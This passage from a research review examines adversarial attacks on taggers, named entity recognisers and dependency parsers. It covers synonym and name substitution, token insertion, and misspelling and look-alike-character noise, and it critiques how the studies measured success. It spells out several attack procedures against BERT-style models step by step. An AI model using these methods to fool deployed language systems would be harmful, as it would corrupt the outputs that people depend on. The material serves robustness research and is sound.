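Subtracting the failures on original sentences removes part of the distortion. The combined sentence-level failure rate rose by 25.9 points after substitution and by 43.3 points after the generator's rewrite. Only 54.3% of the original sentences had passed, so at least 48% of those failed after substitution and at least 80% after the generator's rewrite. These effects are large, but they still depend on the references.

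The two references also bias the comparison in the generator's favour, because they supplied its training reward and then judged its output. The gradient step had no such advantage, since it uses only the victim's own loss. The volunteers' figures are therefore the better guide to how the two methods compare.

### What the volunteers' figures show

Volunteers found errors in 26 of the generator's 50 sentences and in 8 of those altered by substitution. The samples are small, so the 95% ranges are wide, at roughly 38% to 65% for the generator and 8% to 29% for substitution. The ranges still do not overlap, so the generator's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

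It is much less clear that substitution did any harm. The volunteers found 1.8% of tags wrong after substitution, below the victim tagger's 2.45% error rate on ordinary test sentences. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Manning found that more than half of the errors measured against the treebank may be questionable. If the volunteers accepted all of those tags as correct, the victim's usual error rate would be about 1.1%, and 1.8% would be a modest increase. Fifty sentences of average length contain about 1,200 tokens, too few to rule out a true rate of either 1.1% or 2.45% after substitution.

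The same volunteers would have settled this if they had also checked the tags of the original sentences. Han and colleagues had them rate the fluency of those sentences but report no count of tagging errors in them. The generator's 8.1% is well above either estimate of the usual rate, so its effect is probably real. The human evidence on substitution is compatible with it having no effect.

The volunteers may also have seen the references' tags, since Han and colleagues say that they evaluated tagging in the same way as parsing.

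Attacks on text classifiers show a similar gap between automatic and human judgements. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts no longer had the same meaning. Many apparent successes were therefore not valid adversarial examples. The equivalent flaw in an attack on a tagger is that the reference tags are wrong for the altered sentence.

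Even the substitution method does not isolate the effect of changing one word. The gradient step moves the vectors of all the words in the sentence at once, so several words can change, and Han and colleagues do not report how many did. If their program repeated the sign error described earlier, a correct version might also have been more effective.

### The two printed examples

Han and colleagues print two of the generator's successes:

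| Original | Rewritten | Victim's error |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks kept falling. | But stocks went falling. | *But* tagged as a proper noun (NNP) instead of a conjunction (CC) |
| Market crumbled. | The market went. | *The* tagged as a proper noun (NNP) instead of a determiner (DT) |

Both are real errors, since no competent annotator would call *but* or *the* a proper noun here. Each rewrite adds a word at the start and replaces the verb. The victim mistagged the added word but tagged the replacement verb and every unchanged word correctly, so neither example shows a successful word substitution or an indirect error.

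The errors are surprising in such an accurate tagger, because *the* is one of the most common words in English and often begins a sentence. Both wrong tags fall on the capitalised first word of a very short sentence, which suggests that the generator may have exploited one weakness repeatedly. Two examples cannot establish that, and Han and colleagues do not break down the errors by word or tag. A breakdown would be useful because a tagger that only mistags capitalised first words is easier to fix than one that fails in many different ways.

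### The tagging tests in TextFlint

TextFlint, a software toolkit for checking the robustness of language systems, includes a more direct test of word substitution. It has two tests designed for part-of-speech taggers (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

SwapMultiPOS replaces a noun, verb, adjective or adverb with a word that can have more than one part of speech. In an example from Gui and colleagues, *There is an apple on the desk* becomes *There is an imponderable on the desk*. *Imponderable* can be a noun or an adjective, but between *an* and *on* it has to be a noun. They argue that anyone with a little English could see this without knowing what the word means. Such a sentence is therefore a genuine adversarial example if a tagger gets it wrong.

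SwapPrefix changes a word's prefix and keeps the rest, so that *a prefixed string* becomes *a transfixed string*. The ending usually determines the part of speech, so the tag should not change. Gui and colleagues exclude five prefixes that can change it, such as *en-*, which turns the noun *danger* into the verb *endanger*. SwapPrefix mostly measures how well a tagger handles unusual words, whereas SwapMultiPOS measures whether it uses context to resolve ambiguity.

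The expected tags are less reliable than the *imponderable* example suggests. According to TextFlint's documentation, SwapMultiPOS replaces adjectives by default. Most English adjectives come before a noun, where another noun can also appear. If the program changed *the heavy loss* to *the gold loss*, *gold* would most naturally be a noun, but the test would still label it an adjective and mark a correct tagger wrong. Replacing nouns after an article, as in the printed example, is safer.

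By default, SwapMultiPOS and TextFlint's prefix test may also change up to two words in a sentence, according to their documentation. Measuring the effect of a single substitution requires lowering that limit to one.

These tests are fixed and do not search for a tagger's weak points. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *TextFlint*, the shorter conference version, that the program makes its changes without reference to the system under test. The error rate is an average over the chosen substitutes, so it has the same limits as a test with random noise.

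Neither version gives accuracy figures for SwapMultiPOS or SwapPrefix, although the project ran more than 67,000 evaluations across 12 tasks. The clearest result for taggers comes instead from converting a whole text to capital letters. Gui and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the performance of almost all the systems they tested it on, in tagging and in one other task. This fits the mistakes on *But* and *The*, since a tagger that relies on capitals to recognise proper nouns would be vulnerable in both cases.

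The human ratings are also not very specific to tagging. Crowd workers scored 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each change on a scale of 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues found that the average grammar score across the whole toolkit fell only from 3.95 to 3.83, but that average includes many changes unrelated to tagging. A sentence as odd as one about an imponderable on a desk might well score lower than most.

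### Other tests, and attacks on newer taggers

*Property-based Test for Part-of-Speech Tagging Tool* (Jin, Chen and Xie, 2021) avoids the problem of unknown true tags in another way. It uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks whether two outputs are consistent with each other. For example, adding a second sentence after the first should not change the first sentence's tags. If it does, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and the tester does not need to know which.

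Jin and colleagues tried two groups of such checks, one using adverbial clauses and the other using appended sentences, and found defects in three widely used tools, spaCy, NLTK and Flair. These edits are larger than a word substitution, but the appended-sentence check is useful evidence about indirect errors. It leaves every word of the original sentence in place, so any change in those words' tags must come from the added text. The same idea would work for single words if the tester chose substitutes that clearly leave the other words' correct tags unchanged. It would miss cases in which the tagger makes the same mistake before and after the edit.

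Some later papers on adversarial text mention parts of speech but attack other systems. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, target text classifiers. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) attacks programs that detect misinformation and compares the tags of the text before and after an edit. In one of its examples, replacing a web address with a full stop reduced five tags to one, because the tagger had split the address into five tokens. Anyone testing a tagger by comparing the two lists of tags position by position would then find false errors throughout the rest of the text.

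No direct word-substitution attacks seem to have been published between 2024 and 2026 on fine-tuned transformer taggers, prompted language models, or taggers for languages other than English, though a small study could easily have been missed. The measured success rates therefore come from one recurrent tagger from 2016, tested on English newspaper text. Han and colleagues' method needs only a tagger's output, so it could in principle be used against current systems, but their figures can't be used to predict how often it would succeed.

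## Controlled attacks on named entity recognisers and parsers

Researchers have attacked named entity recognisers more often than part-of-speech taggers. Most of the recognisers they attacked were built on transformer encoders such as BERT. Current taggers have much the same design, so these attacks are probably the best available guide to how taggers would respond to a changed word.

A recogniser has to find where each name starts and ends, as well as its type. In the usual scheme, the first token of a name gets a "begin" label, any later tokens get "inside" labels, and everything else is "outside" (O). B-LOC therefore starts the name of a location and I-LOC continues it. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, give this example of an attack:

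| Token | Correct label | Label after *purchased* replaces *bought* |
|---|---|---|
| The | O | O |
| Republic | B-LOC | O |
| of | I-LOC | O |
| China | I-LOC | B-LOC |
| bought | O | O |
| flowers | O | O |

The recogniser now misses the first two words of the name and tags only *China*. These errors are all indirect because the edit did not change the name.

Token accuracy is a poor measure for named entity recognition because most tokens are outside any name. *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, by Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, reports that 83.2% of tokens in CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text, are labelled O, meaning outside any name. A program that labelled every token O would therefore get 83% of them right but find no names. Researchers instead report F1, which combines the share of true names that the program finds with the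 share of its reported names that are correct. A name normally counts as correct only if its type and both ends are right.

### Editing a name and editing its context

An attacker can replace the name or the words around it. Changing *Japan* to *China* in *Tokyo is the capital of Japan* makes the sentence false, but as Dirkson and colleagues note, the last word is still a country, so its label should not change. If the recogniser mislabels the new name, it may not have learned that name, or it may be using the context poorly. Editing the context instead avoids this ambiguity, because the recogniser had already labelled the same name correctly.

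However, context edits are more likely to change the correct labels. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) gives the example of *Wilson*, which is a company when the sentence mentions *rackets* but a person when *guidance* replaces that word. An edit can also create a name, as in a Chinese example from *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023). An automatic attack replaced the word for *world* with the word for *WTO*, an organisation, so the old label was no longer correct.

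### Attacks on BERT with synonyms and new names

Dirkson and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on the same models. Their attack on the context needs the recogniser's scores but not its weights:

1. Delete each context word in turn and measure how far the score for the name's correct label falls. The words that cause the largest falls come first.
2. Collect up to 50 synonyms for the top word.
3. Discard any synonym that has a different part of speech or changes the meaning of the sentence too much, as measured by a program that compares sentence vectors.
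4. Use a synonym that makes the recogniser mislabel the whole name. If there is none, use the one that does most damage to the correct label's score and go on to the next word.

The attack never changes other names in the sentence. To attack the name itself, Dirkson and colleagues drew 50 random names of the same type from the dataset, removed those that changed the sentence's meaning too much, and counted the attack as successful if any of the rest fooled the recogniser.

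The table gives their results for BERT as percentages of the names it originally labelled correctly. The figures in brackets show how many of the mislabelled names BERT missed altogether and how many it assigned to the wrong type.

| Dataset | Mislabelled after context edits (missed / wrong type) | Mislabelled after a name edit (missed / wrong type) |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, news | 36.3% (47% / 53%) | 97.5% (21% / 79%) |
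| W-NUT 2017, online discussions | 42.2% (61% / 39%) | 89.5% (71% / 29%) |
| NCBI disease, biomedical | 20.2% (100% / 0%) | 99.2% (100% / 0%) |
| BC5CDR, biomedical | 38.8% (90% / 10%) | 99.4% (86% / 14%) |

The NCBI data has only one type of name, so a model cannot assign the wrong type. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained from scratch on scientific text, did worse than the original BERT on both biomedical datasets. It mislabelled 26.4% and 45.0% of names after context edits.

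On the two general datasets, a single substitution was enough in over 75% of cases. The replaced word was usually within a word or two of the name and was often a verb. This is good evidence that changing one word can cause indirect errors in a transformer encoder.

Dirkson and colleagues also report that context edits left another 51.0% of the CoNLL-2003 names partly mislabelled, for a total of 87.3%. That total is probably too high, because a one-word name cannot be partly mislabelled and more than half of the names in the test set are single words. The "partial" figure is higher than the full one in all their experiments, as it would be if it already included the fully mislabelled names, and in that case the correct total is 51%.

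The rates for name edits are high partly because the attacker has up to 50 attempts. If each name independently had a 7% chance of fooling the recogniser, at least one of 50 would succeed 97% of the time. The 97.5% in the table could therefore come from a recogniser that handles most new names correctly.

The filters also let some bad examples through. Dirkson and colleagues found that the proposed synonyms included *paddled* for *surfed* in *surfed the Internet*, and that *open* was changed to *openness* despite the part-of-speech check. Four doctoral students rated the grammar of samples from two of the datasets, and context edits lowered the scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5. The students did not check whether the original labels were still correct, so the share of successful attacks that were invalid is unknown.

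### Choosing which words to change

Chen and colleagues tested whether it helps to target the words that are most informative about a name. They compared five ways of choosing context words:

- at random
- by part of speech, taking nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs
- by grammatical links to the name
- from noun phrases near the name
- by a gradient calculation of how strongly each word interacts with the name

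The attack replaced each chosen word with a dictionary synonym or a word generated by RoBERTa, a transformer encoder like BERT. Changing five words per sentence lowered BERT's F1 by about 10% to 20% on three datasets.

Choosing the words to replace by the gradient method or at random did the most harm, and choosing them by part of speech generally did the least. Random choice also changed the meaning of the sentences more, so some of its apparent success may come from edits that changed the correct labels. RoBERTa's suggestions did more harm than synonyms, but they may have the same problem, since a word with a different meaning can fit the same gap, as *guidance* and *rackets* can. Both kinds of replacement did less harm on W-NUT 2017. Chen and colleagues suggest that its text is so short and noisy that a recogniser cannot rely much on context anyway.

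Other estimates of how much it matters which words are attacked vary widely. When Dirkson and colleagues removed the ranking step from their attack, its success on CoNLL-2003 fell from 37.3% to 9.5%. Such a large drop is hard to explain, because the attack can still work through every context word in the sentence. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their attack. Choosing words at random lowered its success rate by 5% on CoNLL-2003 and 10% on OntoNotes, a larger collection with 18 types of name.

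The attack uses gradients to find the most important words, which may be part of a name or of its context. On CoNLL-2003, it caused an error in 36% of sentences when it could change one word, 45% with two and 54% with three.

### Moving part of a name

Yang and colleagues designed an attack that tries to avoid changing the correct labels. It copies the first or last token of a name to another place in the sentence:

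1. Run the recogniser on the original sentence and record the names it finds.
2. Rule out all positions inside a name or within two tokens of one.
3. Insert the first or last token of a name at one of the remaining positions.
4. Run the recogniser again. The attack succeeds if any label has changed, apart from those within two tokens of the insertion.
5. If none has, hide the original name and run the recogniser once more. The attack also succeeds if this changes the label of the inserted token.
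6. Otherwise, try the next token or position.

In one example, inserting *Fischer* at the start of a sentence made the recogniser miss *Paul Fischer* later on, which is a clear indirect error. In another, the recogniser labelled an inserted *South* as a place, but not when *South Korea* was hidden. This shows that the two labels are connected, but step 5 does not check which is correct.

Against RoBERTa, the attack succeeded on 67.1% of sentences in W-NUT 2017 and 70.0% in the English part of OntoNotes. In the English OntoNotes data, 17.1% of names could trigger the change described in step 4, and 52.6% could trigger the change in step 5. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on step 5, the weaker test. Both tests also compare the new labels with the recogniser's earlier output, so a change that corrects a mistake counts as a success.

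Success rates in Chinese were higher, at 91.7% on a news dataset and 86.9% on OntoNotes. The Chinese sentences are about twice as long and contain more names, which gives the attack more positions to try. A version that replaces a word instead of inserting one did slightly better on all four datasets, with rates from 67.8% to 92.3%. In either version, a stray surname at the start of a sentence would make it harder for people to read, and Yang and colleagues measured sentence quality only with automatic scores.

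### How much more harm name edits do

*SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) gives a more direct comparison because it runs the same attack with and without permission to alter names. It applies a toolkit for attacking sequence labellers, also called SeqAttack, to a BERT recogniser and 256 sentences from CoNLL-2003. A misspelling attack limited to five character edits caused an error in 78% of sentences when it could alter names and in 27% when it could not. Raising the limit to 30 edits, still without changes to names, increased this only to 30%, so the position of the edits mattered far more than their number.

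Simoncini and Spanakis also tried replacing whole context words, rejecting any substitute that was itself a name. The most effective version succeeded on 44% of sentences but changed 22% of the tokens on average. In one example, changing *standings* to *ranking* made BERT miss the name *Super G*. Their scoring does not count new names that the recogniser wrongly detects.

*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) altered the OntoNotes test set and ran six recognisers on it. It looked up each name in Wikidata and replaced it with another of the same narrow class, such as *Beijing* with *Bari*, both big cities. It also hid up to three context words and filled the gaps with words that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th.

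*Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks* (Walkowiak, 2025) compares the Polish recognisers Liner2, a CRF with hand-written features, and WiNER, which uses a Polish version of RoBERTa. Each adversarial edit changed one name or one nearby word.

| Recogniser and dataset | Original F1 | Context edited | Names edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with CRF, OntoNotes (Lin and colleagues) | 84.6 | 77.3 | 40.5 |
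| BERT with CRF, OntoNotes (Lin and colleagues) | 90.6 | 85.8 | 59.2 |
| RoBERTa with CRF, OntoNotes (Lin and colleagues) | 92.4 | 87.2 | 63.4 |
| BERT with CRF, OntoNotes (Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues) | 90.3 | 79.6 | 51.1 |
| Liner2, mixed Polish texts (Walkowiak) | 86 | 84 | 76 |
| WiNER, mixed Polish texts (Walkowiak) | 89 | 85 | 71 |
| Liner2, Polish economic texts (Walkowiak) | 88 | 86 | 76 |
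| WiNER, Polish economic texts (Walkowiak) | 92 | 91 | 75 |

Name edits did more harm in every case, but Lin and colleagues' figures exaggerate the difference. According to a footnote, they kept only names that the recognisers under test mislabelled in isolation, so these names were bound to be difficult. An F1 of 63.4 on such names suggests that RoBERTa often used the context successfully. Lin and colleagues also selected the context edits, keeping versions that lowered the weakest recogniser's score.

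Walkowiak describes no such selection of names, and the gap is still large. Name edits lower the scores by 10 to 18 points, and context edits lower them by 1 to 4. These scores are not directly comparable with the others because they include tokens outside names.

Walkowiak concludes that the CRF, Liner2, is more robust because its scores fell less. They did fall less after name edits, but WiNER started higher and the two finished close together. On the mixed texts, WiNER completely missed 8.7% of names after name edits, while Liner2 missed 22.2%, so WiNER would still be better for someone who needs to find as many names as possible.

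All the recognisers in these experiments learned the task from labelled text, so the results don't show how a large language model would respond if a user simply asked it to list the names.

### Substitution attacks on dependency parsers

A dependency parser links each word to its head, the word it depends on. An adjective's head, for instance, is usually a noun. The standard score is the share of words that the parser links to the correct head.

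Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, attacked a recurrent parser using sentences from the Penn Treebank. In *The link between the futures and stock markets ripped apart*, changing *stock* to *exchange* made the parser give four words the wrong head. *Stock* and *exchange* are both singular nouns and the structure of the sentence is the same, so a substitution can cause parsing errors without changing the part of speech.

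The attack takes substitutes from BERT and keeps only those to which a tagger gives the same part of speech as the original word. It leaves pronouns, articles, conjunctions and numerals alone. An error counts only if it affects a link that is not attached to the replaced word, so every success involves an indirect error. The results for the basic version of the parser were:

| Limit on words changed | Black-box: average words changed | Black-box: success | White-box: average words changed | White-box: success |
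|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 42% | 0.60 | 55% |
| 10% | 1.52 | 49% | 1.50 | 68% |
| 15% | 2.23 | 51% | 2.40 | 77% |

These effects can reach distant parts of a sentence. In a separate experiment with looser rules, Zheng and colleagues changed up to three words in one phrase and looked for new errors in another. Their white-box attack succeeded on 28.7% of sentences when at least one word separated the two phrases.

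Giving the parser part-of-speech tags as extra input reduced the attack's highest success rate from 77% to 69%. This modest benefit probably depends on the rule that substitutes must keep the same tag. If an edit also caused tagging errors, the tags given to the parser would be wrong.

Three postgraduates who study parsing checked a sample and judged that 80% of the white-box examples and 75% of the black-box ones kept their original structure. Counting only that 80% would lower the top white-box rate from 77% to about 60%.

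Wang, Che and colleagues (2021) show how important such checks are in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples replaces *had* with *were* in *Most of those freed had spent at least 25 years in prison*. The substitution passes the part-of-speech check, but the new sentence makes no sense.

Wang and colleagues drew substitute words from four sources and added filters one at a time. The attack's success rate was 89% with only the part-of-speech filter. It fell to 75% when they also required similar meanings, to 71% when they added a grammar checker, and to 44% when they excluded substitutes that made the sentence much less probable under GPT-2. With all the filters, reviewers judged that 85% of the examples kept their structure. The success rate with only the part-of-speech filter was twice the rate with all of them, which is a reason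 to distrust results from tagger attacks that filter substitutes only by part of speech.

None of these rates can be compared directly with a tagger's, because a parser chooses each word's head from all the other words in the sentence, whereas a tagger chooses from a short fixed list. A parser can also make errors when every tag is right, as in the *exchange* example. The same applies to the parser results that Han and colleagues report alongside their attack on taggers.

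### Separating unfamiliar words from sensitivity to context

A replacement name may be rare, or it may not suit the sentence. In Dirkson and colleagues' experiment, one replacement for *U.S.* was *Tavildara*, a village in Tajikistan. On three of their four datasets, the names that caused BERT to make errors were significantly rarer in the training text than the ones they replaced, which supports the view that BERT depends on names in its training text. The exception was CoNLL-2003, where BERT could recognise *New York* but fail on *NEW YORK* because of the capital letters, even though the name was familiar.

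Context edits leave less ambiguity about the name, but they can also introduce unfamiliar words. Dirkson and colleagues found that BERT was vulnerable to rare synonyms such as *salubrious* for *healthy*. Such a failure shows that the recogniser is sensitive to context, but it might not react the same way to an ordinary word.

Wang and colleagues tested how far an attack on a parser depends on unfamiliar words. The attack succeeded on 55.3% of sentences when it could use any suitable word, and on 45.5% when it could use only words from the parser's training text. Unfamiliar words therefore explain at most about ten percentage points, and most of the successes do not depend on them. Part of the drop may instead reflect the smaller choice of substitutes. A similar test for named entity recognisers would use only replacement names that the recogniser labels correctly in other sentences.

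The altered sentences were less effective against other parsers. The success rate fell from 55.3% to 45.0% on the same parser trained from a different random starting point, and to between 25% and 28% on versions that used different word vectors. Many of the edits thus exploited weaknesses of one trained model, and an attacker who developed the edits on a different model would succeed less often.

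## Benchmarks that misspell or disguise words

Misspelling a word makes it unfamiliar to a tagger but usually doesn't change its part of speech. In *The clerk will recrod the heavy loss*, readers can tell that *recrod* is a misspelling of *record*, so its correct tag is still verb. An experimenter can therefore misspell words in thousands of sentences and still use the original tags as the correct answers, without the filters and reference taggers that word substitution requires.

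### What a tagger loses when letters change

Taggers rely partly on suffixes and capital letters, and scrambling a word's letters can remove both clues. In one published example, *Adversarial* becomes *idaAasvrler*, which no longer starts with a capital or ends in the adjective suffix *-al*.

Transformer encoders have a further weakness, because most of them do not read whole words. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer works from left to right and always takes the longest piece that fits. Suppose its vocabulary contained only *recorded*, *record*, *rec*, *rod*, *ed* and the single letters:

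| Written form | Word pieces |
|---|---|
| recorded | recorded |
| recroded (two letters swapped) | rec + rod + ed |
| recordwd (neighbouring key hit) | record + w + d |

The correct spelling is a single piece, and the encoder has learned from many sentences how that piece is used. The first misspelling splits into three pieces, one of which is an unrelated noun. The second keeps the stem but loses the ending that marks a past form. BERT-style taggers usually predict a word's tag from the vector of its first piece, so the tag in the second row would depend on the information the encoder puts in the vector for *rec*.

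Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect in five tokenizer families. Changing one character added, removed or replaced 2.7 to 3.7 pieces on average, whereas deleting a whole word affected only 1.0 to 1.7. But when the same number of pieces changed, word edits moved the model's sentence vector about three times as far as character edits did.

The damage also depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025) compared tokenizers and found that those that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because a single typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that already use small pieces split the misspelt word more consistently.

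### Disguising letters with look-alikes

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, replaced letters with characters that look similar. Their program, VIPER, goes through a text and replaces each character with a fixed probability, the perturbation level. It needs no information about the victim. The substitutes come from one of three lists:

- The picture-based list compares 24-by-24-pixel images of characters and offers up to 20 of the closest. It sometimes changes the letter itself, for instance from *h* to *b*.
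- The description-based list uses the official Unicode names, so any character described as a form of small *a* can replace *a*. Some of these look quite different from the original.
- The "easy" list has one hand-picked substitute for each letter, with an accent above or below it, such as *ĉ* for *c*.

Six university students and employees tried to restore disguised sentences. On average they recovered at least 93% of the characters in every condition, even when VIPER had altered 80% of them. With the easy list they restored 75% of sentences perfectly, about the same as the 72.5% they copied perfectly when the sentences were unaltered.

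If mistakes were independent, people who recovered 93% of characters would get every letter right in only about 70% of five-letter words (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). The real share is probably higher, since mistakes are likely to cluster in the hardest words. A reader can also often tell a word's part of speech without every letter. But the volunteers restored spellings rather than assigning tags, so the experiment supports the answer key only indirectly.

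The computer tests used the description-based and easy lists. Eger and colleagues disguised newspaper text and ran three taggers on it: their own recurrent tagger, which builds its word vectors from characters, and two feature-based taggers, Marmot and the Stanford tagger. With 40% of characters altered, all three fell below 60% of their score on clean text. A tagger that normally gets 97% of tokens right would get 58% or less.

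That is very heavy noise. At a level of 40%, about 92% of five-letter words contain at least one disguised letter (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). Even at 10%, about four in ten do.

Performance fell more on chunking than on tagging. A chunker is a sequence labeller that groups words into phrases, using "begin" and "inside" labels like those of a named entity recogniser. The largest loss Eger and colleagues report across all tasks and settings is 82%, and they give chunking as the example. The scoring probably explains part of the gap, because one wrong label can make a whole phrase count as wrong, whereas a tagging error affects only one token.

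The easy list did almost exactly as much damage as the description-based one, although people found it much easier to read. A character's resemblance to a familiar letter apparently helps these systems very little if they haven't learned the character itself. The recurrent tagger had a vector for each of 30,000 characters, but those vectors contained almost no information about appearance. For example, the vectors closest to that of *e* included those of several Chinese characters.

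A separate test on 1,000 online comments measured how often such a model's vector for a disguised comment was closer to the vector for the original than to the vector for a random comment. This was true 98% of the time with 10% of characters replaced, but only 38% of the time with 40% replaced. Reading text character by character therefore does not protect a model against unfamiliar characters.

### The Zéroe benchmark

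Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, extended this work to ten kinds of edit and tested them on RoBERTa. They trained their tagger on 13,000 English sentences labelled with the 17 universal tags, and it tagged about 97% of tokens correctly in clean text. They then altered the test sentences at levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table lists the nine edits they used for tagging, from most to least harmful at the highest level, and shows how each one changes the word *attacks*.

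| Edit | Effect on *attacks* | Accuracy at 0.2, % | At 0.5, % | At 0.8, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | at:ta:ck:s | 81.4 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| Look-alike characters | (*are* becomes *āre*) | 80.5 | 48.1 | 22.4 |
| All letters shuffled | tstkaac | 82.1 | 58.1 | 40.5 |
| Keyboard typos | attaxks | 85.1 | 62.4 | 41.0 |
| Vowels removed | ttcks | 85.2 | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural typos | attacs | 85.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |
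| Inner letters shuffled | aacttks | 86.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| Last letter cut | attack | 88.6 | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| Phonetic respelling | attaks | 90.6 | 89.1 | 89.0 |

The natural typos are mistakes that people made while editing Wikipedia. For the phonetic edits, one neural network turned each word into sounds and another turned the sounds back into letters.

Eger and Benz report that inserted symbols lowered the tagger's score by more than 80 points at the highest level, natural typos by around 40, and phonetic respelling by at most 10. These losses are relative to the clean score. In absolute terms, inserted symbols reduced accuracy by just under 79 points, to barely above the 16% expected from always choosing the most common tag. The reported figure of 40 for natural typos is too low by either measure, since the table shows a fall of about 47 points.

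The ranking partly reflects how much text each edit changes. For inserted symbols, the level sets both the share of words altered and the chance of a symbol at each gap between letters, so raising it alters more words and adds more symbols to each. Truncation removes at most one letter from a word. Phonetic respelling often returned the original spelling, and the program discarded results that sounded too different, so many of the chosen words did not change. The gap between the most and least harmful edits is 10 points at a level of 0.2, compared with 71 at 0.8.

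The tenth edit joins neighbouring words, as in *attacksare*. Eger and Benz left it out of the tagging test because the joined word would have no proper tag. *Willrecord*, for example, combines an auxiliary and a verb. Joining words would also leave the tagger with one token where the answer key has two.

### Edits that damage the answer key

Some of the remaining edits also put the true tags in doubt. Shuffling all the letters of a word often makes it unreadable, and Eger and Benz say they do not expect people to cope well with it. They included it for completeness, but a sentence that readers cannot decipher is not an adversarial example, however badly the tagger does. For the other edits, they relied mainly on earlier research into reading and did not run their own tests with readers.

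In the benchmark's example of truncation, *attacks* becomes *attack*, which loses the plural ending but is still a correctly spelt word. Under the Penn Treebank scheme, the correct tag would arguably change from plural noun to singular noun. The universal tag is noun for both forms, so the answer key remains correct with that tag set.

But the missing letter can weaken the evidence for a neighbouring word's tag. In *The clerks record losses*, the plural subject helps to show that *record* is a verb. After truncation, *The clerk record losses* could be a noun phrase about losses of records. Cutting the last letter can also produce a word of a different class, as when *they* becomes *the* or *and* becomes *an*. In many sentences, an annotator would recognise the intended word from context and tag it accordingly. Where the context does not reveal the mistake, the benchmark may count a reasonable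 answer as an error.

### Average losses and single edits

VIPER and Zéroe alter many words or characters at random, so their results are averages under noise that is often heavy. Zéroe's lowest level, which alters at most about a fifth of the words in a sentence, comes closest to measuring the effect of a single edit. At that level, look-alike characters lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, or roughly four extra wrong tags for every five altered words. Truncation lowered it by 8.4 points, or about two for every five.

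Those rates are still not the chance that a single edit will succeed, because most sentences contained several altered words. Each altered word in those sentences had a damaged context as well as a damaged spelling. The scores also do not separate direct from indirect errors.

At the highest level, however, the tagger must have made many indirect errors, on tokens that had not been altered. Zéroe altered no more than about 80% of the words, and it never inserted symbols into tokens of one or two characters, which include most punctuation. Well over a fifth of the tokens must therefore have been intact. If the tagger had labelled all of those correctly, its accuracy could not have dropped to 18%.

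Two technical problems could explain the low scores. The inserted symbols could include spaces, which might have misaligned the words and tags. Eger and Benz also note that disguised text splits into so many pieces that the end of a sentence may exceed the model's length limit. But either problem would have prevented any version of the tagger from scoring well, and a version they retrained on inserted symbols tagged 81% of tokens correctly on the same test. The damaged context is therefore the more likely cause.

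An attacker searching for the worst edits would have many to choose from. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017), an early study of noise in taggers and translation systems, points out that a word can be misspelled in many ways. Replacing one letter of an eight-letter word with another of the 26 gives 200 possible misspellings, and shuffling the six inner letters gives up to 720 arrangements.

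Eger and Benz found that the loss grew roughly in line with the amount of text changed, and concluded that an attacker mostly needs to alter many characters. That holds for random edits, but an attacker who picks the right letter in the right word may not need to alter as many.

### Models that read characters or images

The most recent published test of Zéroe's edits on part-of-speech taggers appears to be in *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PIXEL, an encoder with no vocabulary. PIXEL draws the text as an image, cuts the image into small squares and processes those. On clean English, it tagged 96.7% of tokens correctly and BERT 97.2%.

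Look-alike characters reduced BERT to 38%, while PIXEL stayed above 92%. Most of the other edits had little effect on either model. RoBERTa's results look very different, but they aren't directly comparable because Rust and colleagues applied the edits during training as well as testing. Their results come from a single run of each model. They suggest that training on edited text can largely compensate for typos and missing vowels, but that BERT's vocabulary remains a serious obstacle with look-alikes.

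Results for unfamiliar alphabets support that explanation. When BERT's tokenizer cannot represent a word, it replaces the word with a marker for unknown text. In Coptic, this marker makes up 94% of the tokenizer's output, so BERT could identify few of the words. It tagged only 26.5% of tokens correctly, even after training on Coptic sentences. PIXEL, also pretrained mainly on English, tagged 96.0% correctly.

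No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured deliberate character noise on a part-of-speech tagger. Recent work on other tasks suggests that the weakness persists in models that read word pieces:

| Study and task | Noise | Models reading word pieces | Models reading characters or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, sentence similarity | 10% of characters replaced at random | keep 49–55% of clean score | keeps 70% (characters) |
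| *MIXAR*, word prediction and question answering | 10% of letters replaced by look-alikes | keep 26–56% | keep 54–83% (images) |
| Tang and colleagues, sentence classification | 40% typos | keeps 76–80% (BERT) | keeps 93–97% (PIXEL) |

Tao and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison, because they gave the character model and the word-piece models the same final training. The character model still lost 30% of its score, so splitting words into pieces accounts for only part of the damage. *MIXAR* (2026) tested models that generate text. As in tagging, image-based models handled look-alike characters better than the others but were still quite vulnerable.

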